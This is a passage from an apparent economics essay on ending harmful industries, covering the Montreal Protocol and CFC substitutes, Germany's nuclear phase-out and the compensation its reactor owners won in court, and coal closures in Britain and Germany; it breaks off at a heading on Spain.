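The alliance with environmentalists didn't last. Congress imposed a windfall tax on CFCs in 1990 so that producers could not keep all the extra income from selling a scarcer product. It also limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that still damage ozone, though much less than CFCs. DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40% of future demand with HCFCs.

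### Whether substitutes existed before the treaty

Many writers say the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes for CFCs were ready. If they are right, it offers little hope for technologies without ready substitutes. Dugoua (2025) carried out the first quantitative test of this explanation in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*.

The study follows 14 molecules that experts at the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve come from a December 1988 scientific review and two from histories of the treaty. Dugoua searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every known name of each molecule, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mention at least one. Few of these patents and articles date from before 1987, and their number was not rising much then.

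Research on CFC substitutes might have grown after 1987 for reasons unrelated to ozone, so the study compared it with research on hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, of which Dugoua (2021) listed 171. These pollutants have many of the same industrial uses as the substitutes but nothing to do with the ozone layer. The study excluded three that firms had proposed as replacements for CFCs. It also adjusted for differences in the molecules' uses with software that sorts documents by the words they contain.

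The main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose patents mentioning a typical CFC substitute rise from 5 a year to 30, while those mentioning a typical pollutant rise from 5 to 10. General growth in research accounts for 5 of the 25 extra patents. The other 20 are the estimated effect of the treaty, an increase of 400% on the original 5.

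A second method, synthetic control, gives smaller results. It weights the pollutants so that their combined record best matches that of the CFC substitutes before 1987, then uses the combination to predict what would have happened without the treaty.

| Comparison | Patents | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| CFC substitutes before and after 1987 | +551% | +594% |
| Difference-in-differences | +400% | +500% |
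| Synthetic control | +135% | +180% |

Even by the smallest figure, patents more than doubled. The rise becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, a delay about as long as new research takes to appear in print.

Patents for substitutes climbed gradually after the treaty, with no spike. This counts against the European producers' suspicion that companies had been hiding a finished substitute, since those companies should have rushed to patent it as soon as the treaty created a market. The gradual climb is still compatible with the profit explanation, because Maxwell and Briscoe claim only that DuPont had made limited progress and expected to be good at making more progress.

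Substitutes for CFCs were only partly available in 1987. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, and one, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. Companies could also easily make big early cuts by recycling CFCs or leaking less of them. But a complete phase-out needed years of work that had barely begun, because nobody knew how to make most of the substitutes cheaply, whether they were safe to breathe, or how to redesign equipment to use them.

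The study is less conclusive about whether the treaty itself caused the work on substitutes. Scientists tied the ozone hole to CFCs in March 1988, DuPont announced its phase-out the same month, and American companies expected stricter domestic laws. All three affected CFC substitutes but not benzene, so the comparison can't separate their effects from the treaty's. Dugoua tested one rival cause, pressure from consumers, and found that patents rose just as much for substitutes that do not go into consumer products. The fear of stricter domestic laws is harder to rule out as a cause.

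Economists who model treaties tend to predict that countries will agree only to what costs them little, so a treaty would achieve almost nothing. Dugoua accepts that the 1987 targets were modest, but they were binding, so companies invested in research. This lowered the expected cost of further cuts, and governments then agreed to a full phase-out in 1990. On this view, a weak treaty can be worth having if it is enforceable and governments can tighten it.

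### How a temporary policy can redirect research

John Hicks suggested in 1932 that inventors try to save on whatever has become expensive. From the 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and others developed the modern theory of directed technical change, in which researchers are also drawn to large markets and to fields where they can build on earlier work. A dirty technology with a head start therefore attracts most new research, which increases its lead.

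In 2012 Acemoglu and three co-authors applied this to the environment, and concluded that a temporary policy can work if the clean technology is a good enough replacement for the dirty one. Suppose the dirty technology has a quality of 100 and the clean one 40. All research goes to whichever is better, and improves it by 10% a year. Without a policy, the clean technology stays at 40. If the government makes dirty research unprofitable, the clean technology passes 100 in the tenth year. The government can then withdraw the policy, because researchers will choose the clean technology anyway. If it withdraws the policy after five years, the clean technology has only reached 64, so research goes back to the dirty one.

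In the same example, if the government waits ten years before acting, the dirty technology will have reached 259, and the clean one will need 20 years to catch up instead of ten.

CFCs fit the first half of this theory better than the second. Companies did redirect their research once they expected limits, and DuPont abandoned its programme in the early 1980s when it no longer expected them. But governments never lifted the ban, so nobody has tested whether the change would have lasted without it. Electronics firms that no longer needed solvents would have had little reason to return to CFCs, but refrigerator makers might well have gone back, since the new refrigerants cost more to produce.

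### How the treaty dealt with losers and holdouts

Rich countries first had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1989 and halve it by 1998, a schedule slow enough to let companies run existing equipment for much of its normal life. Governments then tightened the schedule as the scientific findings grew more worrying and substitutes improved. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to the start of 1996. Production in rich countries ended about 21 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

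A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have kept making cheap CFCs and taken business from members. The treaty therefore restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and in products containing them, with the threat of extending the restrictions to products made with them. Suppose a country saves $20 million a year by staying out and makes a $40 million profit on refrigerator exports. A trade ban costs it $10 million if members buy a quarter of these exports, so it stays out, but $30 million if they buy three quarters, so it joins. Once it has joined, staying out becomes more costly for the next country. The treaty now has 198 members, and its trade rules are probably one reason, though by the 1990s countries also had fewer reasons to want CFCs.

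Developing countries had a good case for different treatment. Rich countries used more than 80% of all CFCs and had caused most of the damage, while poorer countries were just beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year were given ten extra years to comply. They still worried that they would have to buy expensive new chemicals from the companies that had sold them the old ones.

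In 1990 rich countries agreed to a Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new machinery and would have spent $1 million on replacements anyway, the extra cost is $2 million. The Fund has also paid to close CFC plants in China and India, which makes it partly a buyout. But rich countries refused to make their companies license the new technology, so small producers in poorer countries were the main losers.

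Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into the Fund since 1991. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

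Developing countries accepted legal limits partly in return for money, but the donors decide every three years how much to give. This looks like a mild form of the commitment problem. However, the large unspent balance suggests that a shortage of cash has not been the only constraint. The three-year cycle also gives recipients some protection, since they can refuse tougher limits at the next negotiation.

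### Recovery of the ozone layer

In its last full assessment, published in 2022, the treaty's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). The next one, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

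The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong and persistent polar winds, and says recovery remains on track. A year earlier the hole had been among the smallest in decades, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend.

The treaty's old exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products is a more serious concern. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) identify continuing industrial emissions as a cause of delay in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with space debris, could set recovery back by up to a decade.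 Governments postponed a decision on the issue in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

### Replacing the replacements

Many users of CFCs and HCFCs moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, some of them thousands of times as strong as carbon dioxide. Maxwell and Briscoe noted in 1997 that some car executives already doubted whether the HFC then used in car air conditioners would remain acceptable.

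By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10% to 15% a year. The Montreal Protocol had led companies to adopt HFCs, which are safe for the ozone layer but harmful to the climate. A theory that sorts technologies into clean and dirty can fail to account for this, because a substitute may be clean in only one respect.

Governments responded in October 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the ozone treaty. Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the schedule:

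| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| Developing countries with later deadlines | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Negotiators could reuse the staggered deadlines, the Fund and a treaty that every country had already joined. As with CFCs, some producers supported the restrictions while selling the substitutes. Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerants, and its rival Honeywell both backed the amendment and sold newer refrigerants that cause much less warming. Incumbents can profit from each successive ban if they own the next substitute.

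World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The secretariat expects the amendment to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. allAfrica reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it by mid-November 2026.

Compliance is harder to check than these totals suggest. Atmospheric measurements show more HFC-23, one of the most potent of these gases, than countries' reports can account for. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, governments encouraged members to voluntarily share data on the gap and asked scientists to investigate further. The governments could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

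## Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations

The companies that gave up CFCs could sell their customers another chemical, but a nuclear reactor has only one use. In 2010 Germany's 17 reactors produced about a quarter of the country's electricity at a good profit. The last three closed in April 2023, almost 23 years after the government and the owners first agreed on a phase-out. The owners accepted the first plan, sued over a later one and received about 2.4 billion euros.

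### How the movement against nuclear power reached government

Closing a reactor slightly lowers the risk of an accident for millions of people, which is a very diffuse benefit. Many Germans organised against nuclear power, although Olson's argument suggests that people who share such a benefit would not. Protesters gathered at planned nuclear sites from the 1970s, and their numbers grew after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive fallout over much of the country. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, notes that opposition to nuclear power became one of the Green party's founding principles. A party can offer its activists seats and careers, selective incentives that a scattered public usually lacks. German voting rules also give seats to any party with 5% of the vote, so a committed minority could enter parliament.

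In 1998 the Greens joined a national government led by the Social Democrats (SPD). Four companies, E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall, owned nearly all the reactors. Both sides had reasons to bargain. The government wanted to phase out nuclear power without a court ordering it to pay compensation, and the companies wanted to know how long they could keep operating. No new reactor had started up since 1989, so the companies were defending old plants rather than a growing business.

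### An allowance of output instead of a closing date

The government and the companies agreed on terms in June 2000, and an act of 22 April 2002 made them law (Federal Constitutional Court, 2020). The act banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still produce. A reactor had to close once it used up its allowance.

The negotiators based the allowances on a working life of 32 years, which they thought long enough for an owner to recover its investment and make an adequate profit. A reactor that had run for 16 years by 2000 and produced 10 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year would, with 16 years left, have an allowance of 160 TWh. If it then broke down for a year, the owner could produce the missing 10 TWh later, whereas with a fixed closing date in 2016 the owner would have lost that year's sales.

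Companies could also transfer output from an old reactor to a newer one that was cheaper to run. Like the trade in lead credits, this saved money without changing the total.

The total allowance was generous, at 2,623 TWh, or about 262 years of output from a typical reactor, and the government had deliberately used favourable assumptions about how much each reactor could produce. RWE also received an allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had already closed permanently, and in return dropped a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The government also promised not to disrupt the reactors' operation while they used up their allowances.

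By the agreement's standard, an owner whose reactor ran for its full allowance would have no stranded asset. This made the plan much easier to accept than an early closing date. But because the law set no final date, a company could use up its allowance slowly and hope for a friendlier government.

### The extension of 2010 and its reversal

A government friendlier to nuclear power took office in 2009, when Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats formed a coalition with the liberal Free Democrats. In December 2010 it allowed the reactors to generate another 1,804 TWh, enough to extend their lives by 12 years on average. It also introduced a tax on nuclear fuel, which would take back part of the profit from the extension.

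The extension had been law for three months when a tsunami on 11 March 2011 caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima in Japan. Around 250,000 Germans joined protests in the following days and weeks. Merkel's government took eight older reactors offline, at first for three months, but they never restarted. World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016), an industry report, criticises the government for shutting them down without independent advice on whether they were safe.

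On 30 June 2011 the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to cancel the extension and give every reactor a closing date, the last at the end of 2022. Parties that had fought over nuclear power for decades voted together. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas deliveries, the government let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023.

The companies objected to the 2011 law, but they had less to lose than their reactors alone would suggest. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate that the closures reduced operating profits from nuclear power by $1.6 billion a year. But scarcer electricity raised prices, so coal plants earned about $0.7 billion more. The four nuclear companies owned many of those plants, and the fuel tax would have taken much of the profit from running the reactors longer. *The costs of nuclear phase-out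 in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, concludes that the switch to coal cost the companies little overall.

### What the Constitutional Court decided in 2016

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall asked the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down the 2011 law. The Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* upheld most of it. The Court ruled that closing the reactors was not expropriation, because the state had taken nothing for itself or anyone else. The law only limited how owners could use their property, but such a limit could still require compensation if it was disproportionate or treated similar owners differently.

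| What the companies lost | Did the state owe compensation? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,804 TWh granted in 2010 | No | It was a recent political gift that the companies had done nothing to earn |
| 81 to 88 TWh from 2002 that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce | Yes | The allowance was itself compensation, and E.ON and EnBW could use all of theirs |
| Investments made because of the 2010 extension | Yes | Parliament had encouraged them |
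| Investments made to produce the 2002 allowances | Not separately | Paying for the lost output already covered them |

The companies therefore received nothing for their largest loss but were entitled to payment for a much smaller one. They had built their reactors at their own expense and could run them indefinitely until the state limited that right in 2002. The 2002 allowances compensated them for the limit. A later government that withdrew part of the allowances was taking back compensation, so it needed a stronger justification than a change of political opinion.

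Vattenfall stood to lose about 46 TWh, or 30% of its original allowance, mainly because the law closed its Krümmel reactor after only 27 years. RWE stood to lose between 36 and 42 TWh. The two companies could have tried to sell the unusable output to E.ON and EnBW, but the Court did not consider this a reasonable solution because there were only two possible buyers.

Parliament could have avoided this problem in the 2011 law without delaying the end of nuclear power. E.ON and EnBW had more time than they needed to use up their allowances, so it could have staggered the closing dates differently among the companies. Instead, it rewrote a carefully negotiated arrangement in a few months.

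The companies also argued that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. The Court largely agreed about the facts but still allowed parliament to react. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), when a technology is very risky and depends on public acceptance, parliament may take into account an event that only makes people more aware of the danger. This gives governments considerable freedom to close a dangerous industry if they honour earlier promises to its owners.

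### Vattenfall's arbitration and the 2021 settlement

Unlike the German companies, Vattenfall could also bring a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign energy investors, because it belongs to the Swedish state. In 2012 it sought about 4.7 billion euros from Germany before an arbitration tribunal at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes in Washington.

In 2018 parliament passed a law to correct the faults that the Federal Constitutional Court had identified in its 2016 judgment, but the law required the companies to try to sell their unusable allowances before the state would pay them, without telling them the terms of payment. In 2020 the court ruled that the government still had not done what the 2016 judgment required. The government and the companies agreed on a settlement in March 2021, which also ended Vattenfall's arbitration before the tribunal reached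 a decision.

| Company | For output it could not use | For wasted investments | Total (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | – | 1,425 |
| RWE | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | – | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | – | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| **Total** | **2,285** | **142.5** | **2,427.5** |

The settlement valued lost output at 33.22 euros per megawatt-hour. Vattenfall received less than a third of what it had asked the tribunal for. Because the tribunal never ruled, we can't tell whether the treaty claim raised the payment or only put pressure on the government to settle.

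The government's changes of course explain only part of the settlement, although critics often blame them for all of it. The state would have owed none of this money if the 2002 law had stayed in force, but only about 6% of it paid for investments that the 2010 extension had encouraged. The rest paid for output that the companies could have produced with better closing dates. Reversing a policy is expensive if people have already acted on it, and haste can add to the expense.

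The state also had to refund more than 6 billion euros of nuclear fuel tax, plus interest. The tax had remained in force until the end of 2016, even though parliament had cancelled the reactors' longer operating lives in 2011. *Second Win* explains that the Constitutional Court declared the tax void in 2017 because the state can't simply invent new kinds of tax. The refund was larger than the settlement, but it resulted from a badly designed tax, not from closing the reactors.

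### Who pays for the waste

Nuclear waste stays dangerous for far longer than any power company is likely to survive. German companies had to set money aside for disposal, but much of it was tied up in their own businesses, so taxpayers would have had to pay if one had gone bankrupt. The commitment problem was reversed in this case, since the state could not rely on the companies' promises.

In 2017 the companies transferred about 24.1 billion euros to a public fund. The state took over storing the waste and building a permanent repository, while the companies remained responsible for dismantling the reactors and packing the waste. The payment included a surcharge of about 35%, which freed the companies from covering any shortfall.

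Suppose the expected cost of storage is 100 million euros, so the companies pay 135 million. If the real cost is 120 million, the fund has 15 million left over. If it is 200 million, taxpayers must pay the other 65 million, unless the fund has earned that much on its investments.

The companies paid immediately instead of promising to pay decades later, when their reactors would no longer be earning anything. This arrangement protects taxpayers if a company goes bankrupt but exposes them to cost overruns, which are a serious risk because Germany has not yet chosen a site for its most dangerous waste.

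### Deaths from the coal that replaced nuclear power

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They used machine learning to predict how much electricity each German power plant would produce in any hour, given demand, weather, fuel prices and other conditions. They then estimated the effects of the closures by comparing a scenario with the closures to one in which the reactors kept running.

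The closures reduced nuclear output by an average of 53 TWh a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 TWh more and gas plants 8.3 TWh more, while net imports rose by 10.2 TWh. Wholesale electricity prices were about 4% higher, and carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36 million tonnes a year. The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

| Effect of the closures | Billions of dollars a year |
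|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher cost of producing electricity | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident and waste costs | −0.2 |
| **Net cost** | **About 12** |

The total depends heavily on the value given to a life. The study uses $7.9 million, and at $3 million the net cost falls to $6.4 billion. A second method, based on pollution monitors near power plants, puts the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion. Jarvis and colleagues treat the two results as consistent, although the second is about half the first. The later journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a more cautious range of 3 to 8 billion euros a year.

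These figures include more than the cost of Merkel's reversal, because the study compares the closures with reactors that keep running, whereas the 2002 law would have closed them eventually. By the Constitutional Court's figures, the 2011 closing dates prevented at most 88 TWh of the output allowed in 2002, less than twice the annual loss in the study. Most of the cost therefore comes from having a phase-out at all, or from cancelling the 2010 extension, rather than from replacing the allowances with fixed dates.

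*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, gives much larger totals of 24,000 early deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026. It covers more years, including those after the last reactors closed, but its average of more than 60 million tonnes a year is also well above the 36 million that Jarvis and colleagues found. Both studies conclude that the closures made Germany burn more coal than it otherwise would have.

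The extra deaths caused little political trouble. Doctors can't attribute a particular case of heart disease to a particular power station, so victims and their families don't know that the pollution harmed them. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. A government that reduces a frightening risk can therefore increase a less visible one without much opposition. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011, years before it agreed to pay coal companies to close their plants.

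### How defenders of the exit reply

The most obvious defence of the closures is that a serious accident could be ruinous. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that the chance of an accident similar to Fukushima in Germany between 2011 and 2032 would have to be one in three to justify them. Shutting the reactors about ten years early would cost $12 billion a year, or roughly $250 billion over those 21 years, and the highest estimates of the damage from Fukushima are about $750 billion.

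The chance of a major nuclear accident in Germany was probably far lower than the closures needed to break even. One estimate gives a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were as dangerous as the average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years would be between 0.4% and 1%. Even if the closures cost 3 billion euros a year, the lowest published estimate, that chance would have to be about 9% for them to break even.

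Defenders can answer that an accident in densely populated Germany might cost far more than the one at Fukushima, where the wind carried much of the fallout out to sea. But with a 1% chance of an accident, the damage would have to exceed 6 trillion euros, more than Germany produces in a year, to match even the lowest estimate. A society may still choose to pay heavily to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, and the Constitutional Court treated that choice as a political decision that experts could not settle.

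Waste is a weaker argument for closing existing reactors early. Germany must build a repository for the waste it already has, and closing the reactors only reduces how much is added. The studies reviewed by Jarvis and colleagues put the combined cost of accidents and waste at 1 to 4 euros per megawatt-hour. Even if that cost were $30 per megawatt-hour, the closures would bring benefits of only $2 billion a year.

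Supporters of the exit also argue that wind and solar power replaced the reactors. Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, and coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010. By 2025 renewables supplied 62% of German electricity and coal 22.4%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Niemcy w kryzysie. Odejście od atomu było błędem* (2026).

If the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar plants could have replaced coal instead. The argument therefore works only if the exit caused Germany to build more renewables. It may have, since the government raised its 2020 renewables target from 30% to 35% of electricity after Fukushima. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by crediting the exit with the entire increase, about 30 TWh a year by the end of the period. The exit's net cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year. Their data end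 too early to show whether the exit helped renewables in the longer run.

Carsten Schneider, the SPD environment minister, argued against a return to nuclear power in 2026 because it had already cost taxpayers billions and still needed state support after three quarters of a century (ERR's *Merz*). This is a good argument against building new reactors, but a much weaker one against running old reactors that are already paid for. Extending their lives would still have required about 500 million euros of investment per reactor, by one estimate.

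### Whether Germany could go back

In January 2026 Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat chancellor, called the exit a serious strategic mistake. Two months later he said he regretted it but it was irreversible. His SPD coalition partners oppose a return to nuclear power, so a majority for it would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany, with which he refuses to cooperate.

Some former nuclear managers and experts are more optimistic than the chancellor about restarting old reactors. In June 2026 a group of them told the government that a restart was technically feasible and sensible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). But the reactors are already being dismantled, which makes a restart more expensive every month. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a comment piece on a study that promised a return to nuclear power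 within four years, argues that the costs would outweigh the benefits.

Building new small reactors would avoid having to repair half-dismantled plants, but no supplier can yet guarantee their price and completion date. RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, has said a private company can't invest in them without those guarantees. Experts in the economy ministry also reportedly doubt that small reactors are ready for the market (ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026)).

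In November 2026, the think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power (Euronews, *Kernenergie*, 2026). But the industry that once fought for its reactors now has little reason to want them back. E.ON and RWE no longer see any use for their stake in Urenco, which enriches uranium for reactor fuel, and the federal government wants to take a stake (taz, *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg*, 2026). Lock-in protected nuclear power while the companies had reactors to defend, but it now makes a return harder.

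## Coal in Britain, Germany and Spain, with and without compensation

Germany compensated the owners of its reactors mainly because it had broken a specific promise to them. People who lose from the end of coal argue more broadly that a country that gains from a change should share the gain with the people the change hurts. Britain did little for its mining towns when the pits closed, Germany has committed more than 40 billion euros, and Spain agreed a much smaller package with its miners' unions. Economists disagree about whether governments should make such payments.

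### The dispute over paying losers

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive in nineteenth-century Britain. He imagined taxing people who now paid less for bread and giving the proceeds to landowners whose income had fallen (Arel-Bundock and Pelc 2021, *Mass Attitudes Towards Public Buyouts of Vested Interest Groups*).

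The test requires only that the winners be able to compensate the losers. Suppose closing a mine brings the public 100 million euros in better health and costs the miners and owners 60 million. The closure passes even if nobody compensates them. Kaldor thought economists should not say whether the government should pay compensation, since that was a political question. Hicks worried that reforms without compensation had left so many victims that people had come to distrust good policy.

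Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, thinks investors should usually bear their own losses when the law changes. In *Transition Policy* (2003), he compares a change in the law to a flood. If the government compensates everyone whose house is washed away, people build too many houses on flood plains, because they enjoy the site in dry years while taxpayers pay for the flood damage.

The same can happen with coal. Suppose a company can build a power station for 100 million euros. The station will earn 130 million if it runs for its full life and 60 million if a climate law closes it early, and the company thinks both outcomes are equally likely. It expects to earn 95 million on average, so it doesn't build. But if it expects the government to cover the 70 million lost to early closure, it expects 130 million either way, so it builds. Half the time, taxpayers then pay 70 million to close a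 power station that wasn't worth building without compensation.

Kaplow says shareholders can protect themselves by owning many different companies. Insurers can also cover risks and charge more for dangerous investments, whereas the government charges nothing for its protection. He rejects the argument that investors should be compensated because they relied on the old law. Investors know that laws change, and they can reasonably expect compensation only if governments usually pay it, so that expectation can't justify paying. He adds that people who want to compensate losers rarely propose taxing those who gain by luck from the same law.

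This reasoning is much weaker for miners, who usually have only one trade. Kaplow accepts that individuals may misjudge risks, though he would often prefer compulsory insurance to payments after the event. He also acknowledges that his main argument assumes the government makes good laws.

In *How to take the sting out of policy transitions* (2015), Trebilcock begins with the politics of getting a reform passed. He discusses Canadian dairy farmers, whose quotas entitle them to sell milk at protected prices. The quotas were worth almost 2 million Canadian dollars per farmer, or 28 billion in total, and the system cost consumers 3.6 billion a year. Many farmers had bought their quotas under the government's own rules. Trebilcock would reduce the protection gradually and compensate farmers for part of what they had paid for their quotas, rather than for the higher market value. Even compensation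 at full market value would cost less than the system cost consumers over eight years.

Refusing to pay compensation can be expensive. In 1985 two American senators proposed ending farm price supports in return for temporary payments to farmers. Congress's budget office estimated the cost at 51 billion dollars over three years, and Republicans rejected the plan as too expensive. *Buy-in for Buyouts* (Arel-Bundock and Pelc, 2023) reports that the old programme then cost 25.8 billion dollars in the first year alone. Canada had more success when it opened its wine market to American competition after 1988. It paid growers 8,100 dollars an acre to pull up low-quality vines. More than 70% of vineyards in British Columbia accepted, and the remaining growers became more profitable.

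Kaplow has two replies to the argument that payments make reform possible. First, payments can buy off opposition to bad reforms as easily as to good ones, and they tend to go to whichever losers have influence. Second, an industry that expects to be paid when it loses a privilege has more reason to lobby for the privilege in the first place.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. A firm policy of no compensation discourages bad investments if it is in place before a power station is built. Refusing to pay for a station that has already run for thirty years can't undo the investment, though it may affect what other companies build next. A government could meet part of Kaplow's objection by paying only for investments made before a published date, if investors believed it would keep to that date.

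### The payment to slave owners in 1833

Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 provided 20 million pounds to compensate slave owners in its colonies, almost 40% of the government's annual budget. The enslaved people received nothing. Only children under six became free at once. The Act required everyone else to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838 or 1840, so their labour formed part of the owners' compensation.

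An extract from Trebilcock's book in Policy Options explains why William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms. Plantation owners were strongly represented in the House of Lords, which could have stopped the bill. The enslaved had suffered incomparably more, but they had no votes in Parliament. A buyout goes to the people who can block a change, who may be the same people who did the harm.

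The case also shows a weakness in the Kaldor–Hicks test. The test starts from existing rights, so in 1833 the owners would have counted as losers in need of compensation and the people they had enslaved as winners who ought to contribute to it. Green suggests judging transition policies by their fairness, their effectiveness and their potential to change politics. The Act may have been the quickest way to end slavery in the colonies, but it was grossly unfair.

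Coal agreements follow a much milder version of the same pattern. Companies, unions and mining regions take part in the negotiations because they can obstruct a closure. People whose lungs or hearts were harmed by coal smoke usually take no part in them and receive no compensation.

### Britain's mines and power stations

In 1981 the threat of a miners' strike made the British government withdraw a plan to close pits. By the time the miners struck in March 1984, the government had stockpiled enough coal to outlast them. They went back to work a year later without an agreement. The state-owned coal industry, which had employed roughly 200,000 people when the strike began, closed most of its mines over the following decade. The last deep mine closed in 2015.

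Miners who left got redundancy pay, but their towns got little to replace the pits. Rhoden and Lee (2026), in *Regional Economic Impacts of the Just Energy Transition*, attribute decades of high unemployment there to specialised skills and a lack of other local jobs. Official unemployment figures understated the damage, because many former miners were on long-term sickness benefits or had stopped looking for work. A trust to regenerate the coalfields began work only in 1999, 14 years after the strike. Rhoden and Lee praise its staying power and local control but think help that arrived after the job losses could do little to prevent the decline.

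Britain continued to burn coal, much of it imported, in power stations. In 2013 the government introduced a tax that topped up the European carbon price, and by 2015 it had reached about 18 pounds per tonne of carbon dioxide. A coal power station emits roughly 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a gas one about 0.4, so the tax added around 16 pounds per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and 7 to that of gas. Coal stations lost business to gas and wind. In November 2015 the government said it would end coal power by 2025, and it later brought the deadline forward by a year. The last coal power station closed in September 2024.

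The British government did not buy out the owners of coal power stations, which is close to what Kaplow would recommend. The owners had years of warning, and most of the stations were old. It also helped that few miners were left to object. An earlier government had defeated the miners, the strongest opponents of closing coal, a generation before, for reasons that had little to do with the climate, and mining towns suffered much of the harm.

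### Germany's coal commission

Germany tried to reach an agreement before it legislated. In January 2019 a commission that included companies, unions, environmental groups and the affected regions recommended ending coal power by 2038, and parliament put this deadline into law in 2020. Parliament also promised up to 40 billion euros to four regions that mine lignite, a soft brown coal that emits more carbon dioxide than hard coal. The two main lignite companies, RWE and LEAG, were to receive up to 4.35 billion euros. Owners of hard coal power stations could bid in tenders for payments to close. Coal workers could stop working at 58 and receive income support until they reached pension age.

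Lignite mining and power generation directly employed about 20,000 people, so the regional funding alone comes to about 2 million euros per job. Most of it is going to infrastructure, research, public offices and business development rather than to the workers themselves. This spending should help whole regions and may create jobs for people who never worked in coal.

The late closing date is also a kind of compensation, since owners can keep using equipment they have already paid for, but it harms people who breathe the smoke. *German voters would prefer a more ambitious timeline to phase out coal* (2019) reports that voters favoured 2025 over 2038 and were willing to pay something for the earlier date. But support fell by about seven percentage points for every 10 euros added to a household's annual costs, so even a modest increase could have removed the majority.

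In 2016 the German government ordered five lignite plants to shut down in stages and compensated their operators, but it had no package for employees until 2020. *Earnings lost in the green transition* (Triantafyllou, 2026) uses this gap to measure what happens to workers without direct support. It compares the pay of workers in electricity and mining with that of workers in other industries, and then checks whether the difference grew more in districts that depended on coal.

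Between 2015 and 2019 the affected workers' annual earnings fell by 8.6% relative to the comparison group, and their days worked fell by 5.4%. Someone on 45,000 euros would have lost nearly 3,900 euros a year. The losses fell almost entirely on power workers, and were largest among middle-aged and less-educated employees. Those who lost or left their jobs mostly stayed in the same district, and some moved to greener firms that paid less, so new green jobs made up for only part of the losses.

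### Spain's agreement with the miners

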